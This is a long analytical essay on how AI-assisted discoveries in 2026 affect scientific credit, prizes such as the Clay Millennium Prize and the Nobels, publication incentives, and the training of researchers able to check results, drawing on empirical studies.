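The institute has published two statements since September, and neither announces a decision. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), it wrote that the problem "has apparently been settled" and hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work. It called its own process "deliberately unhurried". (The page carries the date 11 September, but the institute later gave it as 10 September.)

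The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but it considers the underlying principles still valid. It says these principles concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

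Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) gave a different account. Its headline adds that the institute "withholds $1 million until humans understand it". The institute's rules did not allow it to pay anyone in December 2026, even if every number theorist had understood the proof by then, but the headline makes it sound as though the institute had refused to pay money that was due.

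The headline has some basis, though, because the institute did refer to "the required state of rigorous human understanding", which sounds very much like a condition. The rules require general acceptance and contain no mention of understanding. Until recently the difference hardly mattered, because mathematicians came to accept a long proof by working through it, which took several years in Perelman's case. Lean lets them accept a proof without understanding it, and most mathematicians now seem to accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why.

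A critic could fairly accuse the institute of adding a condition after someone had met the old ones. Mathematicians have accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem for decades, and a proof like that could presumably win under the written rules. The institute's best reply is that it offered the money for broader purposes than finding out whether seven mathematical claims were true. In both its statements, it lists those purposes as showing the public that mathematics has open frontiers, emphasising the value of working on the hardest problems, and recognising achievements "of historic magnitude". It wrote in September that the problems aren't puzzles "akin to fiendish crosswords", where people want only the solution.

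### The Nobel prizes

There is no Nobel prize in mathematics, but Nobel prizes in the sciences have already gone to work involving AI. Alfred Nobel's will refers to "the person" who made the most important discovery. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow one prize to reward two separate works, but no more than three people can share it. They also let each awarding body decide whether its prize can go to an institution, and those that award the science prizes have only ever chosen individuals.

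In 2024, half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins with computers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. That year's physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for earlier work on neural networks, the technology behind AlphaFold and today's language models.

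These prizes rewarded people for building methods. The chemistry committee treated AlphaFold as the achievement, because predicting protein structures had been an open problem for fifty years and Hassabis and Jumper's team had largely solved it. The committee didn't treat each of the about 200 million structures AlphaFold has predicted as a discovery by whoever ran the system. The limit of three laureates left out most of the team, since the main AlphaFold paper has more than 30 authors.

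This reasoning would be harder to apply to a discovery by a general-purpose agent. AlphaFold's builders had chosen the problem and designed the system around it. If an agent based on a general model worked out the cause of a disease, the thousands of people who had trained the model might never have thought about that disease, and the scientist who asked the question might have contributed little else. American patent officials made a similar distinction in 2024, when they were more willing to treat someone as an inventor of a molecule if that person had built the model for that specific problem.

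A Nobel committee would probably look for the people who had shown that the agent was right, so the first Nobel prize for an agent's discovery may go to them. The committee has some experience identifying such people, because it often waits decades to see which findings hold up and matter, and by then a particular group has usually done the decisive experiments.

### An award for using AI

Some newer prizes require winners to have used AI. The first AI for Discovery Award went to four researchers in November 2026, according to China News Service. Nature's awards programme set up the award with a research institute at Boston Consulting Group to honour scientists who use AI responsibly to tackle social challenges.

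- Michael Skinnider, of Princeton University, uses AI to identify unknown molecules in the human body, which might serve as signs of disease or targets for drugs.
- Houriiyah Tegally, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, combines genetic, epidemiological and climate data to improve the monitoring and prediction of outbreaks.
- Kevin Jablonka, of Friedrich Schiller University in Jena, Germany, links experimental results to the scientific literature in chemistry and materials science.
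- Chai Yang, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, develops sensors that process information with AI inside the device.

Each of them gets online training from the consulting firm's experts and $10,000 for the next stage of their research. The sum is small, but the award gives candidates an unusual reason to describe their AI use in detail. Researchers who disclose AI use normally risk losing some of their readers' trust. Candidates also have a reason to exaggerate their AI use. A scientist who solved the same problem with ordinary statistics couldn't win, however useful the solution was.

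### A bounty for an answer

In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the origin of some numbers called seeds, with almost no conditions on who or what found the answer. The US National Security Agency had supplied the seeds, without explanation, for a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet uses to protect data. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in. One of its employees was said to have made them from a joke phrase, which people had been trying to guess.

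In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda reproduced the result and announced that the bounty had been claimed.

Anyone could rerun the calculation and see if the same seeds came out, so nobody had to decide whether Claude was clever, whether a person had helped it enough, or whether cryptographers understood its reasoning. A model can't collect money, but this was a minor problem because Valsorda had offered to triple the bounty if the winner gave it to charity.

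### Paying for the proof, the work or the insight

Valsorda wanted a fact, and the Nobel committees look for an achievement. The Clay institute is trying to reward an achievement and has now indicated that it also expects understanding. The difference decides who, if anyone, has a claim to the money for the Riemann hypothesis:

| If the prize is for | The strongest claim belongs to | What remains to settle |
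| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | Alpöge, perhaps with Anthropic | Almost nothing, since anyone with a big enough computer can check the proof |
| An achievement | Alpöge, for the part he contributed | How much of the proof was his, and how much of it rests on earlier work |
| Understanding | Whoever first explains the whole argument | The hard estimate about primes, which the two readable accounts leave out |

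A $1 million prize just for settling whether a mathematical statement is true would have been simple to run. But it would have added little to AI companies' existing incentives, since the publicity from a famous proof is worth far more to them. A prize for explaining proofs could influence more people, because a mathematician who spends two years explaining someone else's proof currently gets little for it. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules reward the solvers of a problem, and the teams that wrote out the details of Perelman's proof got no share of the 2010 prize.

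Requiring mathematicians to understand a proof also won't guarantee that the winner did much of the work. AI systems have already helped to write one guide to the Riemann proof, and in a year or two they may be able to explain the whole argument clearly enough for any number theorist to follow. Mathematicians would then accept the proof because they understood it, as the institute wants, even if AI had written most of both the proof and the explanation.

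## How do the new rules and tools change what researchers do?

Few scientists will compete for a major prize, and most depend on smaller rewards such as papers, citations, grants and promotions. Scientists who use AI get more of these on average, although it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from AI. Researchers are also producing papers and grant applications faster than archives and funders can read them, so both have begun to ration submissions.

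### More papers and faster careers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in Nature, is the largest comparison. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

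| Measure | With AI, compared with without |
| --- | --- |
| Papers per scientist per year | About three times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | Nearly five times as many |
| Citations per paper per year | 99 percent more |
| Expected time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.3 years instead of 8.7 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |

The first two differences are probably much larger than the effect of AI itself. Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had published a paper that used AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to qualify. If a random 0.75 percent of all papers used AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 60 papers would have a 36 percent chance. AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

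Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which deals with part of this problem, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. One of the career results is also statistically weak. Junior scientists who used AI had a 45 percent chance of becoming project leaders, about 14 percent higher than others, but the reported p-values are below 0.2 in only four of the six sciences, and most fields expect 0.05. Most of the data also predates ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence about scientists who trained neural networks on their measurements than about those who use chatbots or agents.

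Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (published in Science), were better able to separate the effect of AI from that of ambition because they followed the same authors over time. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, identified the words it used unusually often, and searched later abstracts for the same pattern. They treated the date of an author's first matching abstract as the date of adoption, then compared the author's output before and after it with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using a language model.

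Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. Gains ranged from 24 percent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89 percent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This pattern makes sense if AI models mainly save people the trouble of writing in a second language.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect AI adoption only when an author posts a paper. If a scientist finishes a long project and posts three papers in quick succession, the method may date adoption to the first of them, and the burst will then look like an effect of AI. Abstracts are also a poor guide to AI use in the rest of a paper, and heavy editing can hide that use altogether. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable, and they reflect models that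 are now very old.

### Polished writing as a signal

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing still signals good research. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

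This doesn't show that language models make research worse, since authors with weak results may use them more. Publication by June 2024 is also a rough measure of quality, because some of the papers were only a few months old. Whatever the cause, an editor who used to treat elegant prose as modest evidence of care may now have reason to treat it as evidence of carelessness.

Editors and reviewers then need another way to judge papers, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that they will turn to authors' reputations and institutions. That would undo some of the benefit of language models for scientists who write in a second language. These scientists can now submit fluent papers, but editors may give less weight to fluency and more to where an author works.

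Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect something similar in funding. If well-written applications stop standing out, panels may give more weight to preliminary data, established collaborations and past delivery, all of which are easier to get with an earlier grant. They cite a 2018 study of Dutch funding by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which measured what Merton called cumulative advantage before researchers used AI to write grant applications. The study compared early-career applicants who had nearly identical scores but fell on opposite sides of the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often.

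### Do researchers crowd into the same topics?

According to Kitcher, the priority rule is useful because it spreads researchers over different methods. Hao and colleagues found that AI may instead draw them toward similar subjects. They used a model that places papers on similar subjects close together, and measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. The region for AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller than for other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences studied and in more than 70 percent of the over 200 subfields.

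The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, which goes further than the evidence. The figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were less than 1 percent of the total. Science as a whole could have kept or even widened its range while the AI papers clustered in one part of it.

The explanation Hao and colleagues offer is still worrying. The amount of available data helped predict where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's funding and earlier impact did little to predict it. Scientists who cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22 percent less often than scientists who cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups may be working on the same popular problem without reading each other's work. The number of citations AI papers attract gives ambitious young scientists good reason to use AI and avoid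 questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomenon first arose.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging, linking AI adoption to more novel papers as well as more cited ones. This is compatible with AI narrowing the range of topics studied. If ten groups each apply a different new model to the same protein database, each paper may be novel, but all ten study a very narrow range of topics. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited books 12 percent more often and cited slightly newer work, so AI may widen what scientists read even if it narrows what they study. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looks for changes in topic diversity and other features of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, and its general view is the one stated in its title.

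The best evidence on how researchers have chosen topics since ChatGPT's release comes from grant proposals, which scientists write before they do the work. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines confidential proposals from two large American universities, including unsuccessful ones, with all public awards from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It compares proposals by the same investigator, so differences in talent between investigators can't explain the results.

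Proposals written with more help from a language model were more like those the agency had funded the year before. At NSF, awards with heavy use (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than awards with light use (the 25th percentile). At NIH, they ranked about 4 points lower. To check whether this was only a change in style, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The wording changed a lot but the distinctiveness scores barely moved, so the ideas themselves had probably become more conventional.

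At NIH, heavier AI use was also associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5 percent more papers from the resulting grants, but not with more highly cited papers. At NSF, it had no detectable association with funding or the number of papers. These are correlations, so AI use may not be the cause. An investigator might, for instance, use AI mostly for safe proposals and write the risky ones by hand. The data also come from two universities, which can't represent the whole country.

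### Rationing attention

More papers mean more work for the people who moderate them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month, arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets.

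arXiv had already tightened its rules several times, as Gault (2026) recounts. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, and since May anyone who submits AI "slop" has risked a one-year ban. On 1 October it introduced a general limit. Each person can now submit two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for taking up much of the moderators' time.

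The limit gives researchers a reason to hold back weak papers, because each submission, even a rejected one, now takes a place that a better paper might need. But this only affects people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so someone who produces one bad paper every month can carry on as before. The limit also applies to the person who submits, not to the co-authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

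In the first month under the limit, submissions rose again, up 4 percent from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit hasn't reversed the trend, though it may have prevented a bigger rise, and a single month is too little to judge by.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record. A scientist with agents running overnight can go from question to result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science if a person chose the question and judged the answer. The complaint is fair for a productive group with eight sound papers ready. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools, and it seems to have had few alternatives that month, given the moderators it had.

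Conferences have grown even faster. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared a post in which Denny Zhou said the conference had received more than in all its previous years combined. At the 2024 rate of nearly four reviews per submission, ICLR 2027 would need about 232,000 reviews. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). ICML set rules on how reviewers could use language models, and a study of the rules found that scores differed by 0.002 points. Either reviewers ignored the rules or AI help made almost no difference to their scores.

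Some authors submit papers before they have any results. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers that contain invented values, blanks or "TBD" where measurements should be. One paper's tables carry a note that all values are "simulated placeholder results" and an instruction to replace them. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive, but a human author who had typed the tables would probably have noticed that instruction before submitting.

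Funders face the same problem. Smith (2026), in *Funding Forward*, cites an Elsevier newsletter as reporting that grant applications have risen 57 percent since 2022. NIH (2025) found that AI tools had let some scientists submit more than 40 different applications in one round. Since the round of 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, and it doesn't consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

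NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. Its effect will be hard to measure because so much else changed at the same time. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows that NIH made fewer awards in the 2025 fiscal year and fewer again in 2026, with long delays and a government shutdown in between. If Qian and colleagues are right that heavier AI use goes with a better chance of NIH funding, applicants who ignore the ban on AI-written applications may do better than those who obey it, unless NIH catches them.

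### Publish now or keep quiet?

Limits on submissions affect how much researchers publish. Fast agents may also affect when they publish, because publishing a partial result now gives rivals a better chance of completing it. Suppose a mathematician can publish a partial result today for 0.2 units of credit, and the full result is worth 1 unit to whoever finishes first. If she stays silent, she has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, so her expected credit for the full result is 0.6 units.

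If her rivals are slow, she still has a 50 percent chance of finishing first after publishing the partial result. She can expect 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so she publishes. If rivals can use agents to finish in days, her chance might drop to 10 percent. She can then expect only 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so she keeps the result to herself.

This assumes that silence protects her. If rivals with agents are already working on the same problem, her 60 percent will fall too. If it drops to 25 percent, silence is worth 0.25, and publishing, at 0.3, is better again. So fast agents encourage secrecy mainly when the partial result reveals something rivals wouldn't have found, such as an unusual method. Unfortunately, other researchers would most like to see those partial results.

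The calculation also understates the loser's reward by setting it to zero, as a strict priority rule would. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. They used its records to identify cases where two teams were independently working on the same structure, and which team finished first. The losing teams were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. A draft by Hill and Stein (2023) estimates that they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all.

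Scientists think losing is much worse. They guessed that a scooped project would get 59 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). In the example with fast rivals, this mistake is enough to change the mathematician's decision, if she finishes the work either way and citations stand in for credit:

| If the loser gets | Publish now | Stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.60 |
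| 41 percent of the credit (what scientists expect) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 79 percent (what Hill and Stein measured) | 1.01 | 0.92 |

In the last row, for example, publishing gives 0.2 for the partial result, 0.1 for the chance of winning, and 0.9 × 0.79 for the chance of coming second. Publishing is better whenever the loser gets more than 60 percent of the winner's credit.

The third row is probably too optimistic for mathematics in 2026. The losing teams in structural biology had usually done most of the work themselves and still had a structure to publish. A mathematician whose rival's agents finish within a week may have only the partial result, and might reasonably give up on the rest. Mathematicians may also care less about a second proof than biologists do about a second measurement of the same protein. But the table suggests that by giving the runner-up more credit, universities and journals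 could reduce secrecy without slowing anybody down. Giving more credit for partial results would work too, but if the loser got nothing, the partial result would have to be worth more than 0.5 instead of 0.2.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) also found that competition makes scientists rush. Researchers finished the most promising protein structures faster but did them less well. They deposited their findings two months sooner in the most competitive races than for lower-priority proteins. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which supports the view that competition caused the haste. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

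In 2026, Tao warned that people might stop sharing promising directions, and Buckmaster and Alpöge released papers before polishing them as much as they would have liked. These are a few prominent people in one field, and they had just been through an unusually bitter dispute. The record number of arXiv submissions shows that scientists in general haven't stopped publishing, but we can't tell from it whether they still mention their best unfinished ideas at conferences.

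### Could questions and explanations earn more?

More hopefully, if AI makes answers easy to get, scientists may get more credit for work that remains scarce, such as choosing a good question, building a theory, or explaining a result that nobody understands. The crowd at Jack Thorne's lecture on the Riemann proof suggests that mathematicians value explanation, but it doesn't mean that departments will hire people for it.

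So far, the measurable rewards seem to favor data-rich topics and conventional proposals. Citations have gone to AI papers, which cluster where data is already plentiful. At NIH, proposals that relied more on language models were both more conventional and more likely to be funded. Neither finding covers the agents of late 2026, and rewards usually change slowly, since a hiring committee in December mostly reads work from previous years.

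A few institutions are trying to reward other kinds of work. NeurIPS, another big machine learning conference, asked authors in 2026 to say what kind of contribution they were making, according to Voss. Reviewers then judged novelty by the standards of that category, so a negative result or shared infrastructure no longer had to look like a breakthrough. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for good questions that aren't ready for a full application. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. The project has no dataset, agreed measure of success or partner yet. An AI agent can analyse a dataset quickly, but somebody still has to persuade a news organisation to share one. A panel will probably prefer a study of a popular English-language system that already has data, measures and preliminary results.

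Changing what counts in admissions and hiring is harder. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) reports on a Chinese pledge for "slow research", which asked university teachers not to select graduate students by their number of papers. Han Xiaoguang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, was surprised by how sharply public opinion turned against it within a month. The title describes a group of undergraduates who, understandably, can't slow down, because a student who writes one careful paper instead of four gains only if the people reading the application have signed the pledge and follow it.

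There is little direct evidence on hiring. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31 percent fewer junior scientists, but this figure describes who appears on papers, not whom laboratories chose to hire. US hiring figures for 2025 and 2026 would be hard to interpret because the disruption at NIH led institutions to cut staff and graduate places whether or not they used AI. None of these studies examines whether a candidate who explains other people's results, or asks unusually good questions, is now more likely to be hired. Universities could find out by comparing the people they shortlisted before and after 2025.

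## Will people still acquire the expertise that checking requires?

Until now, credit for producing results has also supported a supply of people able to check them. The worry that AI will end this arrangement rests on four premises:

1. Checking results takes expertise.
2. People acquire that expertise mainly by producing results themselves.
3. Credit, and the jobs that come with it, pays for the years they spend doing so.
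4. AI reduces the credit available to beginners.

If all four are true, there will be fewer people who can check AI's work just as there is more of it to check. People do seem to need expertise to check research. But they may not have to acquire it by producing new results, and there isn't yet good evidence that AI is keeping beginners out.

### Does checking take expertise?

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, gives the example of difference-in-differences, a common way to estimate the effect of a policy. Suppose employment rises by 5 percent in a city that raised its minimum wage and by 3 percent in a city that didn't. The method puts the policy's effect at 2 percentage points. But if employment in the first city was already growing 2 points faster every year, the true effect is zero, and the code still runs without an error. A student can see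 when an AI agent has misapplied the method if they have worked through such a case by hand, but not if they have only learned to run the software package.

Expertise isn't always enough to catch an AI's mistakes, though. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study in which experienced radiologists and novice physicians both made more wrong diagnoses when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. AI referees may take over some of the checking, but somebody still has to know when to overrule them.

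### How do beginners learn with AI?

Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Two randomised experiments give the clearest evidence about beginners.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Students who could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface got 48 percent better grades on practice problems than students without it. When they lost access, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. Another group used a version prompted to protect learning by giving hints. Their practice grades were 127 percent better than those of students without GPT-4, and they avoided most of the later harm.

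Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

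The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error in code. Debugging is the part of programming most like refereeing. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
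| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, and they had fixed their own errors.

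An hour with a new software library is a bit like a researcher's first hour with a new technique, but a doctoral student has years to make up for an afternoon of little effort. Both experiments also used AI that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to do more harm, because a chatbot at least makes people think about what to ask.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, for most users, showing these signs one standard deviation more strongly went with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. But he found no significant loss among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among users who started in the AI era and reached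 the main university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice went with higher team scores.

Yao infers that the elite programmers used AI to practise more, while many of the others used it to avoid practising. This is plausible, but a programmer who is improving for any reason will also solve more problems on the first attempt and do better in contests. The link between the two was stronger for people who started in the AI era than for earlier entrants, which somewhat supports his interpretation.

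The closest study to scientific research is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao summarises. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. An average could hide the same split among doctoral students.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites two further experiments with people learning to program. Access to a language model didn't change how much they learned on average, but those who asked it for solutions understood less, and those who asked for explanations understood more. People seem to learn by struggling with a problem, whether or not the answer is new or they had help. So the premise that they learn by producing results is about half right, since producing original results has reliably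 made them struggle but isn't the only way to do so.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most quoted study of deskilling is about experienced doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI before and after the system arrived. In the three months before, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795), compared with 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

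This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Workload may be a bigger problem. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the only change had been that doctors paid less attention without AI, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before.

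Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) found no deskilling among 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
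| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase and might have been expected to improve, so AI could have slowed their learning without lowering their rate.

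*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, which is weak support for a general claim about experts. If the effect is real, it matters more for referees than for authors, because looking for adenomas is a kind of checking. A referee who usually gets a list of errors from an AI system might read less carefully when there is no list.

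### Has anyone studied scientists?

None of these experiments tested whether researchers who use AI become better or worse at judging research. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) leaves the effect of intensive AI use on research skills over time to future work.

In May 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited paper that had seemed to fill part of this gap. An MIT doctoral student had posted the paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", in November 2024, claiming that AI makes scientists' judgement more valuable. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the student had thanked in the paper, asked people not to rely on its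 findings. The paper should not count as evidence for either side.

### Is there less credit for beginners?

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) points out that a doctoral student's work both produces research and trains the researcher. Supervisors and funders have rarely had to ask how much they were paying for each. If an AI system can produce the research more cheaply, the training will continue only if someone is willing to pay for it alone.

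Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. A student's first paper often contains only a decent result. She can still prove it herself for practice, but she won't get much credit for it if a model can do the same. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire. Universities give credit for producing results by convention, and they could change that convention, although they haven't yet changed it much.

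Young mathematicians are worried about how AI will affect their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 70 percent said AI was making them reconsider an academic future, and 76.3 percent expected more difficulty finding an academic post. Worried people were probably more likely to answer, and those reconsidering an academic career may not leave it.

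In *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an anonymous doctoral student describes deciding to quit academia after graduating. The student is leaving because they think the profession is turning into "something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or because AI is better at mathematics. This is one person's account, but it raises a possibility that the four premises leave out. Some beginners might not want the job even if universities found another way to pay them.

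Admissions figures don't yet show an effect of AI:

- At 55 members of the Association of American Universities (AAU), doctoral admissions for autumn 2026 fell 15 percent from the year before. Applications from international students fell 21 percent, while domestic applications rose 3 percent.
- The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that 55 percent of doctoral programmes in physics and astronomy made fewer offers to international students. Changes in offers to US students were fairly evenly spread between increases and decreases.
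- In mathematics, cuts at the National Science Foundation are removing graduate fellowships and postdoctoral positions, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*.

Immigration policy and funding explain the pattern better than fear of AI does. If fear of AI were the main cause, domestic applications should have fallen too. Most of these students applied around the end of 2025, well before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the figures are almost no evidence of how people reacted to the events of 2026.

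### What are students told to do?

Some supervisors are already advising students on AI use, despite limited evidence. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) tells his students at Purdue University to disclose any AI use and strongly recommends that they limit it. He believes mathematical maturity comes from enduring confusion and finding a way out of dead ends. He also advises students to think about a problem on their own before reading the literature, so he objects to getting the answer too early from any source. In meetings, he asks probing questions until a student can justify every claim from first principles.

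A group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a branch of mathematics that grew out of mechanics, takes a more permissive line in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They tell students that "ignoring AI is not an option" and tell supervisors neither to forbid it nor to force it on anyone. Their other advice includes the following:

- Students should keep their prompts and the answers in a kind of lab notebook, check every step themselves, and fully master any result they got with AI's help.
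- They should talk regularly with their supervisor and other mathematicians, and not end up working alone with a machine.
- Supervisors should check whether AI could quickly solve a problem before setting it, much as they would check the recent literature.
- The thesis defence should leave enough time to establish that the student commands every new result.

Rivera and the geometers disagree about how much students should use AI, but both rely on questioning students in person. That seems wise, because bans are hard to enforce and questioning works whether or not a student followed the rules. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in another about a quarter still did after explicit warnings.

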